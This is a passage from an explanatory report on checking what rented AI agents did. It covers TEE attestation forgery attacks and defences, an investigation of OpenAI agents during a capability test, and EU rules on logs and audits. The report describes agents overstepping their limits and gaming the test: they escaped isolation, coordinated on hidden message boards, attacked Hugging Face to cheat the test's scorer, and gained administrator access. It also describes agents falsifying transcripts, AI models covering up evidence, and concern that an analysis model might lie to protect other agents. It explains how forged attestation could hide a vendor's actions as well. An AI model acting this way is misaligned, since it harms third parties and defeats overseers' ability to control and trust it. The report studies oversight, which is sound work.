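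With such a key, the refund agent's vendor could run version 2.3 and sign a quote for version 2.4. A fresh nonce would not expose the forgery, because the vendor could sign it too. Sokolov's method of putting a hash of the action's outcome in the quote would not expose it either, because the vendor could insert the hash of a false outcome. If the shop released its payment password only to servers that passed attestation, the vendor could use a forged quote to obtain the password on an unprotected machine, then issue a 41st refund without recording it.

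The AMD result was narrower. On Zen 5 server processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from ordinary encryption software running inside SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines, despite a recent AMD defence that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. They did not report extracting the key that AMD's hardware uses to sign quotes. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that physical attacks can expose the attestation key itself on TEEs that hold it in main memory, as Intel's do.

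Even under the narrower result, a vendor whose recording software kept its receipt-signing key inside an AMD TEE could extract that key and sign false receipts outside the TEE. The hardware's quotes would still be genuine and would correctly name the approved software.

The researchers also got around attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which run many AI models, without breaking the Nvidia chip. They used their forged Intel attestation to present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A vendor could do the same to make a customer believe that its model ran on protected hardware.

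### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had become public about a month earlier. WireTap came from the same two universities as TEE.fail, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Both work on DDR4 server memory, while TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5.

| Attack | Memory | Intel products | AMD products | Cost of equipment |
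|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | None reported | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 |

The Intel processor generations come from Intel's own notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). The costs of the two earlier attacks come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and from KU Leuven.

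WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it by redirecting protected addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel and AMD's earlier software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack partly by the same team, do not stop Battering RAM.

The WireTap researchers used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX to keep its users' data private, and the network sent them its master secret. With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attacked a non-production copy of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have read BuilderNet's configuration secrets and traded ahead of its users undetected.

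### Why the makers' reply does not help the shop

Intel responded to TEE.fail that it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. It also told the researchers that it could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

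The makers have a reasonable case if the customer is, say, a bank renting servers from a cloud company. The bank wants protection from the cloud company's software and from other tenants, but relies on the company to guard the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, notes that the same company usually keeps the hardware and runs the software that manages the bank's virtual machines. The bank trusts it in the first role but not the second.

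The online shop has a different problem, because it wants evidence about the vendor. A vendor that owns the server has the physical access that the makers exclude from their guarantee. It has no outside security to get past and no time limit. The equipment, at under $1,000, might cost less than a single disputed refund. Chuang and colleagues make a similar criticism of blockchain networks that let anyone join by presenting a valid quote, wherever the machine is.

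The risk of forgery is much lower if the vendor rents the server from a large independent cloud company. The vendor's staff can't open the machine themselves, so they would have to persuade or bribe someone at the cloud company to do it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", arguing that the cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering. That seems right for the refund agent, since a cloud company has little reason to help one of its many customers hide a refund.

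It is less convincing if the cloud company also sells the agent. Microsoft, for instance, would not be an independent host for Copilot, because it operates both Copilot and the data centres Copilot runs in.

The shop cannot tell from a standard quote which of these situations it is in. Rezabek and colleagues point out that the quote certifies what is running but not where, so a service's operator knows who hosts it but the users cannot check. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it uses a well-known cloud and still run the refund agent on a server in its own office.

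### How Intel revoked a key

The TEE.fail researchers set up a public bot that produced fake quotes signed with a genuine Intel key, so others could see the problem for themselves. Intel updated its revocation lists, which it publishes to tell checking services which keys they should no longer accept. It asked those services to make sure their copy dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after TEE.fail became public.

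The bot came with a sample verification program that used a saved copy of the old list, and Intel warned that this program would keep accepting the forgeries. A real checking service with an outdated list would also accept them, so the shop should ask how often its service downloads a new list.

Revocation worked here because the researchers announced that they had the key. A vendor that extracted the key from its own server would have reason to hide it, and its forged quotes would look like genuine ones. Intel invites people to report suspected key misuse, but they would need other evidence to suspect it, such as a refund that appears on the payment processor's list but is missing from the attested software's records.

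Honest owners also need a way to recover after someone steals a machine's key. On Intel's forum, a customer called Elod asked how to restore trust in such a machine, and whether physically inspecting it and then locking it away would be enough. Resetting SGX to its factory state gives the machine a new identity, separate from statements tied to the old one. But a reset can't protect the shop from a vendor willing to extract the new key too.

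### Proving who holds the machine

Several proposals add a signed statement about who controls the server. Most rely on a unique identifier that the manufacturer assigns to each processor or machine. A trusted organisation signs a statement that it owns the machine with this identifier, and the checking service looks for the same identifier in the evidence that accompanies the quote.

| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Main limit |
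|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider-specific keys (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD | Intended only for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, the cloud company or a fleet manager | Intel | No built-in way to cancel one statement |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (Rezabek and colleagues) | The cloud company, through a security chip | Intel in the prototype | Slower, and depends on a second chip |
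| TEE Anchor (Sakurai) | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype, tested on Arm only in emulation |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Processors with a readable identifier | People have to inspect each machine |

Intel's version is the furthest along of those open to any owner of Intel hardware. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe its format in a July draft, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, and stress that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it. Intel's software sets endorsements to expire after five years by default, so one could remain unexpired long after the owner sells the machine. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first release of a tool for creating endorsements.

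If the refund agent's vendor owned the server, it could truthfully state this in a signed endorsement. The shop would then know that the party it wanted to check had physical access to the server. An endorsement is useful to the shop only if it comes from an independent host, and the shop has to decide in advance which hosts it accepts.

TEE Anchor uses a similar idea across several manufacturers' processors. Sakurai measured about 5 extra milliseconds per check on Intel hardware, while Rezabek and colleagues reported 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report from a security chip. A key stolen from a machine outside the organisation would fail the check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. But the design assumes that no attacker can reach the organisation's own machines, and it doesn't cover poor physical security or tampering before delivery.

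According to the Ritual survey, attestation from Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro system includes the provider's signature, but quotes from Google's ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines did not when the survey appeared, so the survey's author could run Google's published start-up software in a basement and get a quote that looked as if it came from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix, and it already signed attestations for Confidential Space, a more restricted service. Amazon's Nitro, however, does not encrypt memory, and the customer has to trust Amazon completely.

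Blockchain networks mostly responded to the attacks by restricting who could take part. The Ritual survey found that every network that published a response either already had controls beyond a valid quote or added some. Secret Network now admits machines hosted on Azure without manual approval, while others need a place on an approved list or a vote. The shop could do the same in its contract by requiring the vendor to use a named independent cloud and supply the cloud's signature with each quote.

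One reader of the survey asked whether this was an admission that TEEs don't work and that everyone should "just trust GCE/Azure/AWS", the three big clouds. The author replied that the clouds fill one gap, physical custody of the machines, and conceded that a government could still compel a cloud company to cooperate. The reader's summary is too harsh, because an attested machine in an independent data centre still limits what the vendor can do and protects against much of the cloud's own software. But the shop still has to trust the cloud company as well as the chipmaker.

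### Newer attacks and the lack of a hardware fix

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes a way to forge AMD attestation reports without physical access to the machine. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker can sign reports for any version of AMD's firmware, including fully patched versions. The attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware. A vendor with its own server has both, and an administrator at a cloud company might too, so guards at the data centre offer less protection against this attack.

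AMD replied that one of its experts "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack starts from a vulnerability that the company disclosed in 2021. This is a weak answer because AMD's remedy for that vulnerability relied on customers checking the firmware version in the attestation report, and the new attack forges that version. A cautious checking service could refuse reports from Milan processors.

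Other recent attacks break a TEE's protections without forging its reports. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research that traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. AMD considers the techniques already known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protection. StackWarp, another 2026 attack, let the host's software corrupt data inside an AMD virtual machine. AMD released an update that also raises the version number in attestation reports, so a checking service can reject machines without the fix.

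No such update is available for the weakness behind TEE.fail. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic. Research groups are designing open hardware meant to resist physical attack, but according to the Ritual survey, this will probably take years.

Researchers made all the forgeries described in public so far, and none of these accounts describes a vendor or criminal using a forged quote against a customer. The absence of such reports is only mildly reassuring. KU Leuven's researchers say that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and a quote signed with a stolen key passes the same checks as a legitimate one until somebody reports the theft.

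## Outside investigators and the attack on Hugging Face

A customer who can't rely on a signed report from the vendor's hardware might want to send people to the vendor's offices instead. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on evidence that customers almost never see, including the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report.

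### Who knew what, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of them on 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages, and on 11 July hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

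Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. It informed Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face's records could show what an intruder had done on its servers, but not what the intruder had been told to do or why it had chosen that target. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, reasoning and tool calls, but its transcripts could not show everything that had happened on Hugging Face's side. Like Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police had a record of an AI's action from the receiving end, but theirs looked like spam, which is much easier to overlook than an intrusion.

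OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the attack. On 4 July, heavy use of an internal system by earlier agents caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the system, which it says erased the messages agents had been leaving for one another there. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and within about a day the new agents were also exchanging messages.

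The switch destroyed evidence, though it may have been a sensible repair. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and none of the messages from the following days' predecessors, so they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the attackers behaved, but they are a poor guide to how many other agents knew about the attack and did not take part.

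In their drafts, the investigators pointed out such gaps, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some were already in the first set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300. The investigators also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

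They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The transcripts also suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the scorer. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own servers.

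Questioning staff also helped. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The investigators could report this explanation but not test it, because their scope did not include what in training caused the behaviour.

The investigators checked the two separate records against each other by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the set captured only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had small gaps. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, but the check is much better evidence of completeness than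 a vendor's assurance.

An investigator could make the same check for the online shop's 41 refunds. If the vendor's transcripts contained no tool call for a refund, the investigator could ask the vendor's engineers why and request the records of other systems with access to the payment account.

### Gaps in the evidence

Besides the message board, the agents communicated through other parts of OpenAI's internal system and sometimes through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the internal system. This matched the investigators' impression, but they did not check the figure carefully.

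OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran the board, so they could have changed old messages. The investigators could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, so a transcript can be wrong even if the vendor is honest and hands over everything it has.

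The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run new experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access too. New experiments might have shown whether the model would behave the same way under different instructions, which is hard to establish from transcripts of one event.

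Several other facts depend on OpenAI's word, including that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. Wijk and colleagues usually mark such claims with "OpenAI stated" or "OpenAI attested", which helps readers separate the investigators' findings from the company's statements.

### The questions OpenAI left out

On 28 July, the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR published an outline of how outside researchers could investigate incidents like this one. Six of the seven questions in the agreement resemble questions in that outline. These six cover which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

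Three questions from METR's outline were missing:

- Was the attack part of a broader pattern?
- Would the agents have done something worse in different circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could OpenAI correct it?

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore describe how 700 agents attacked another company, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them. These exclusions make the investigation less useful to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's agents in future.

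OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The choice is reasonable for a study of that attack. But OpenAI had said in a conference presentation that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, and the investigators did not examine either activity.

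OpenAI published its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see this report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. METR has therefore not necessarily confirmed OpenAI's version of events, even where the two reports overlap.

### Analysis by a model involved in the attack

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and three people could not read more than a thousand of them in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large teams of other agents. OpenAI provided free computing that METR valued at roughly $400,000. At the investigators' request, OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

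GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues therefore had to consider whether it might lie to protect other agents, especially after it had read transcripts of agents working together against their instructions. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have detected one.

The investigators did find ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that another agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the action sound too concerning, since the other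 agents on the message board had approved it.

The investigators checked passages by hand where they could, but the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow. The counts of messages and transcripts are probably sound because they come from fairly simple searches. The estimate of 700 attackers required more interpretation, and the anecdotes about agents' motives required the most. The investigators warn that some of those anecdotes may portray the agents too charitably or exaggerate how well they worked together.

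A model from another company would have reduced the risk of collusion, though it could have made similar mistakes. The report does not state whether OpenAI would have allowed this. With more time, people could also have read more of the transcripts themselves, but the investigators considered a similar study without AI completely infeasible in the time they had.

### Was the investigation independent?

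Critics objected to the word "independent" in the report's title. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions and selected the data, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. It could refuse to invite METR next time, which gave the investigators a reason to be gentle. Some critics preferred the model of air-accident investigations, in which a public body controls its own report, and wanted the law to compel similar access after serious AI incidents. A few argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned how much was out of scope.

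The investigators' first defence is that METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing, which the team used up in the investigation. METR had also reported in August raising commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it did not need OpenAI's fees.

The investigators also disclosed the scope and conditions of their work, as OpenAI had agreed at the start that they could. Their report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. It marks the places where OpenAI withheld figures or details of how the research model was trained and used. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases.

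OpenAI did more than the original agreement required. It extended the agreed two days to six, supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and answered questions while its own staff were still investigating. If it had wanted only favourable publicity, it could have stopped after the first visit.

To their credit, the investigators concede much of the critics' case about incentives. They explain in a footnote that they wanted to keep a good working relationship with AI companies and avoid discouraging others from inviting outsiders in. This affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions.

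OpenAI had too much control for the investigation to be fully independent, as critics say, but that doesn't make the findings unreliable. The public report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company and falsifying records. OpenAI would presumably have removed those details if it had used its powers to hide embarrassing facts. The restriction on scope weakened the report more than the redactions did. Readers have good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but very little outside evidence about how well OpenAI supervised them.

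### Access since the attack

Before 2026, outside assessors mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do more work inside AI companies, but the facts support the argument. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 15 days before the attack began, and most of the attackers were instances of a research model that was not due for release.

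METR has since sought access to models while companies are still training them, and the right to tell readers what a company has withheld. Its approach to transparency, published on 14 October, lets it disclose whether a company used its power to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR also argued that month that companies should protect the tools they use to observe their agents as critical security systems, because AI models had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

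The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help malicious actors or competitors. Outside assessors would examine the private information and publish their reasoning. Anthropic also expects assessors to hold no shares in the company they assess.

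OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access for its own project is not comparable to an employee's.

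METR plans to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.) It would be able to sample versions of the model from different stages of training, transcripts from training and testing, and records of OpenAI's monitoring. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed limits, whereas the summer's investigators had a fixed list of seven questions. But it would see only this run in the first phase.

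The table compares the summer's investigation with two of the new projects at OpenAI.

| Assessor | Time | Access | Restrictions on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | Six days | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and staff; no access to the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
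| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can also publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but it would also make it harder to publish a warning from an employee who disagreed with the company.

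Transluce's last restriction would have been a serious obstacle in July, because the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack was internal and Transluce could not have published its results about it. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public and OpenAI's customers won't see it. Transluce will, however, publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. That is useful because the summer report shows what the investigators received but not everything they might have wanted.

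### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess the chance that its own models will cause a catastrophe, and keeps a fuller version private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

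METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Because METR's conclusion depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it becomes weaker with each more capable model.

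The private version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every statement in it was true.

But the reviewers had seen only a document that Anthropic wrote. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and it preceded the broader access that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR reports that the company's feedback did not change any conclusions.

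METR got much closer to the underlying evidence for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

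METR could publish less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

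Preparing records for outside investigators can also help a company find its own mistakes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were responding to a request to share transcripts with METR when they discovered the set that the company's first search for break-ins had missed. METR had not yet examined those transcripts.

Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues in a personal capacity that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies' safety (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). The companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could show to be true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather see the evidence made public, because standards can't develop if everyone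 has to rely on private judgements.

This objection is persuasive for a claim such as "the risk is low", but less so for a question about particular events, such as whether an agent attacked Hugging Face or issued a 41st refund. An investigator with the right records can answer such a question without first settling how to measure risk. The refund vendor would still have to give the investigator access, which it might refuse to do unless required by contract or law.

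## What European law lets customers and regulators demand

OpenAI could have refused to let the investigators in, but a regulator with a legal right of inspection does not need the company's consent. Two EU laws create rights of this kind. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require some vendors to keep logs and show them to public authorities. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to secure a right to inspect the companies that supply their most important technology. The online shop with the refund agent probably can't use either law, but both show what a customer or regulator can demand when a vendor can't refuse.

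### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, regardless of whether it is an agent. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The law firm Cobalt gives recruitment and creditworthiness assessment as examples. The Act also classifies AI as high-risk in certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

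An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, unlike one that refunds the price of a jacket. If the shop's agent also decided which customers could pay in instalments, it would probably be assessing their creditworthiness, and the high-risk rules would apply.

Systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk because they do only a narrow or preparatory task. A recruitment agent that just books interview times might qualify. According to AGORA's copy of the Act as adopted, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the vendor makes this assessment itself and must document it. The vendor can't use the exemption if the system profiles people.

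None of these logging duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. According to its preamble, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national governments' preparations were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then can get a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly.

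### What the logs have to contain

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring by the vendor after sale and by the customer in use. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, according to euaiact.com's *Article 12*.

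The Act gives a minimum list of contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. As DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy, sets out, those logs must show:

- when each use began and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result.

For all other high-risk systems, the vendor has to work out what to record, because the Act gives no specific guidance, as the appliedAI Institute notes. A vendor's log for a recruitment agent should make it possible to trace how the agent ranked people, but the article doesn't settle whether the log must include every tool call and its parameters, so two vendors could both comply with logs that differ greatly in detail.

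### Does the Act require tamper-evident logs?

Vendors of logging software often imply that it does. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, presents hash chains and signatures as part of its answer to the article. A developer's blog post, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), points out that the Act defines no technical standard for automatic recording, though much of the guidance from law firms calls for tamper-evidence. (The date in the post's title is now wrong.)

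Neither Article 12 nor the two articles on keeping logs mention tamper-evidence. Article 15 comes closest, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. That requirement concerns outside attackers, so it does not cover a vendor that edits its own log.

A regulator could still argue that a log the vendor can freely rewrite does not provide the "traceability" Article 12 requires. The technical standards being drafted might also require more, and vendors will have a strong reason to follow them, because under the Act a system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. For now, tamper-evidence is good practice, and a vendor that sells it as an explicit legal duty is overstating the law.

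### Who keeps the logs, and who can see them

The AI Act calls the company that develops and markets a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. For a rented agent, these are usually the vendor and its customer. Articles 19 and 26 require each to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, which is slightly less than six months.

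The phrase "under its control" puts most of this duty on the vendor, because a rented agent's logs are on the vendor's servers. Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions to explain, where relevant, how customers can collect, store and interpret the logs. This helps customers use the logs they can access, but does not entitle them to see everything the vendor holds.

Public authorities get much stronger rights. The table combines Article 21 with the European Commission's *Article 74*, which sets out the powers of the national authorities that enforce the Act.

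| Evidence | When the authority can get it |
|---|---|
| Documents showing that the system complies | On a reasoned request |
| The system's automatic logs | On a reasoned request, if the logs are under the vendor's control |
| Technical documentation and the data used to train and test the system | When relevant, and only as far as the authority's work requires |
| Source code | On a reasoned request, if the code is necessary to assess compliance and other tests and audits have been exhausted or proved insufficient |

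The logs are easier to obtain than the source code, which helps when investigating what an agent did. An authority might still need the code to find out why something is missing from a log. For example, the recording software may have ignored one kind of tool call.

Article 74 also lets authorities remotely use two powers they already have under EU product-safety law. They can make unannounced inspections, and they can obtain samples of a product, under a cover identity if necessary, and take them apart. An inspector could perhaps sign up for a rented agent as an ordinary customer, give it known tasks and compare its log with what happened, much as Datadog did with Copilot Studio.

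When a financial firm uses a high-risk system directly in its financial services, its usual supervisor normally enforces the Act. The authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential, so a customer who complains about a vendor may never see the logs used to settle the complaint.

The Act also protects evidence after a serious incident. Article 73 requires the vendor to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. OpenAI's erasure of its agents' messages in July 2026 shows why such a rule is useful, although this one covers only serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

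A vendor that breaks its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower figure in each pair. The second fine matters most for a log with a refund missing, because it covers answers that are accurate but incomplete.

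### A bank's right to inspect its vendor

DORA, unlike the AI Act, already applies, having taken effect in January 2025. It covers all kinds of rented technology, whether or not they use AI. Suppose a bank, rather than a shop, rents the refund agent and uses it to repay customers for disputed card payments. DORA, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), requires the bank to put certain rights in its contract with the vendor.

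The strongest rights apply only if the agent supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its ability to obey the law. Handling all card disputes might qualify, but drafting polite replies to customers probably would not.

For such functions, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank, anyone it appoints, and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", according to Springlex, an online copy of EU financial law. They can also copy relevant documents on the vendor's premises if those documents are critical to the vendor's operations. The vendor must cooperate fully and can't use other contract terms to obstruct an inspection.

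Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* explains that the bank decides how often to inspect and what to examine, based on the risk. This is much better than the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI set the questions and the dates. A bank that suspected a missing refund could ask to see the agent's logs, the recording software's settings, and a list of everyone who can issue payments.

Even "unrestricted" inspection has limits. Vendors often run many customers' agents on the same servers, so an inspector looking at one bank's records might see another's. In that case, DORA lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels", meaning some other way of checking. Very small financial firms can also agree to leave inspections to an independent third party that the vendor appoints, which brings back some of the conflict of interest that arises when a vendor chooses its own auditor.

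### Shared audits and certificates

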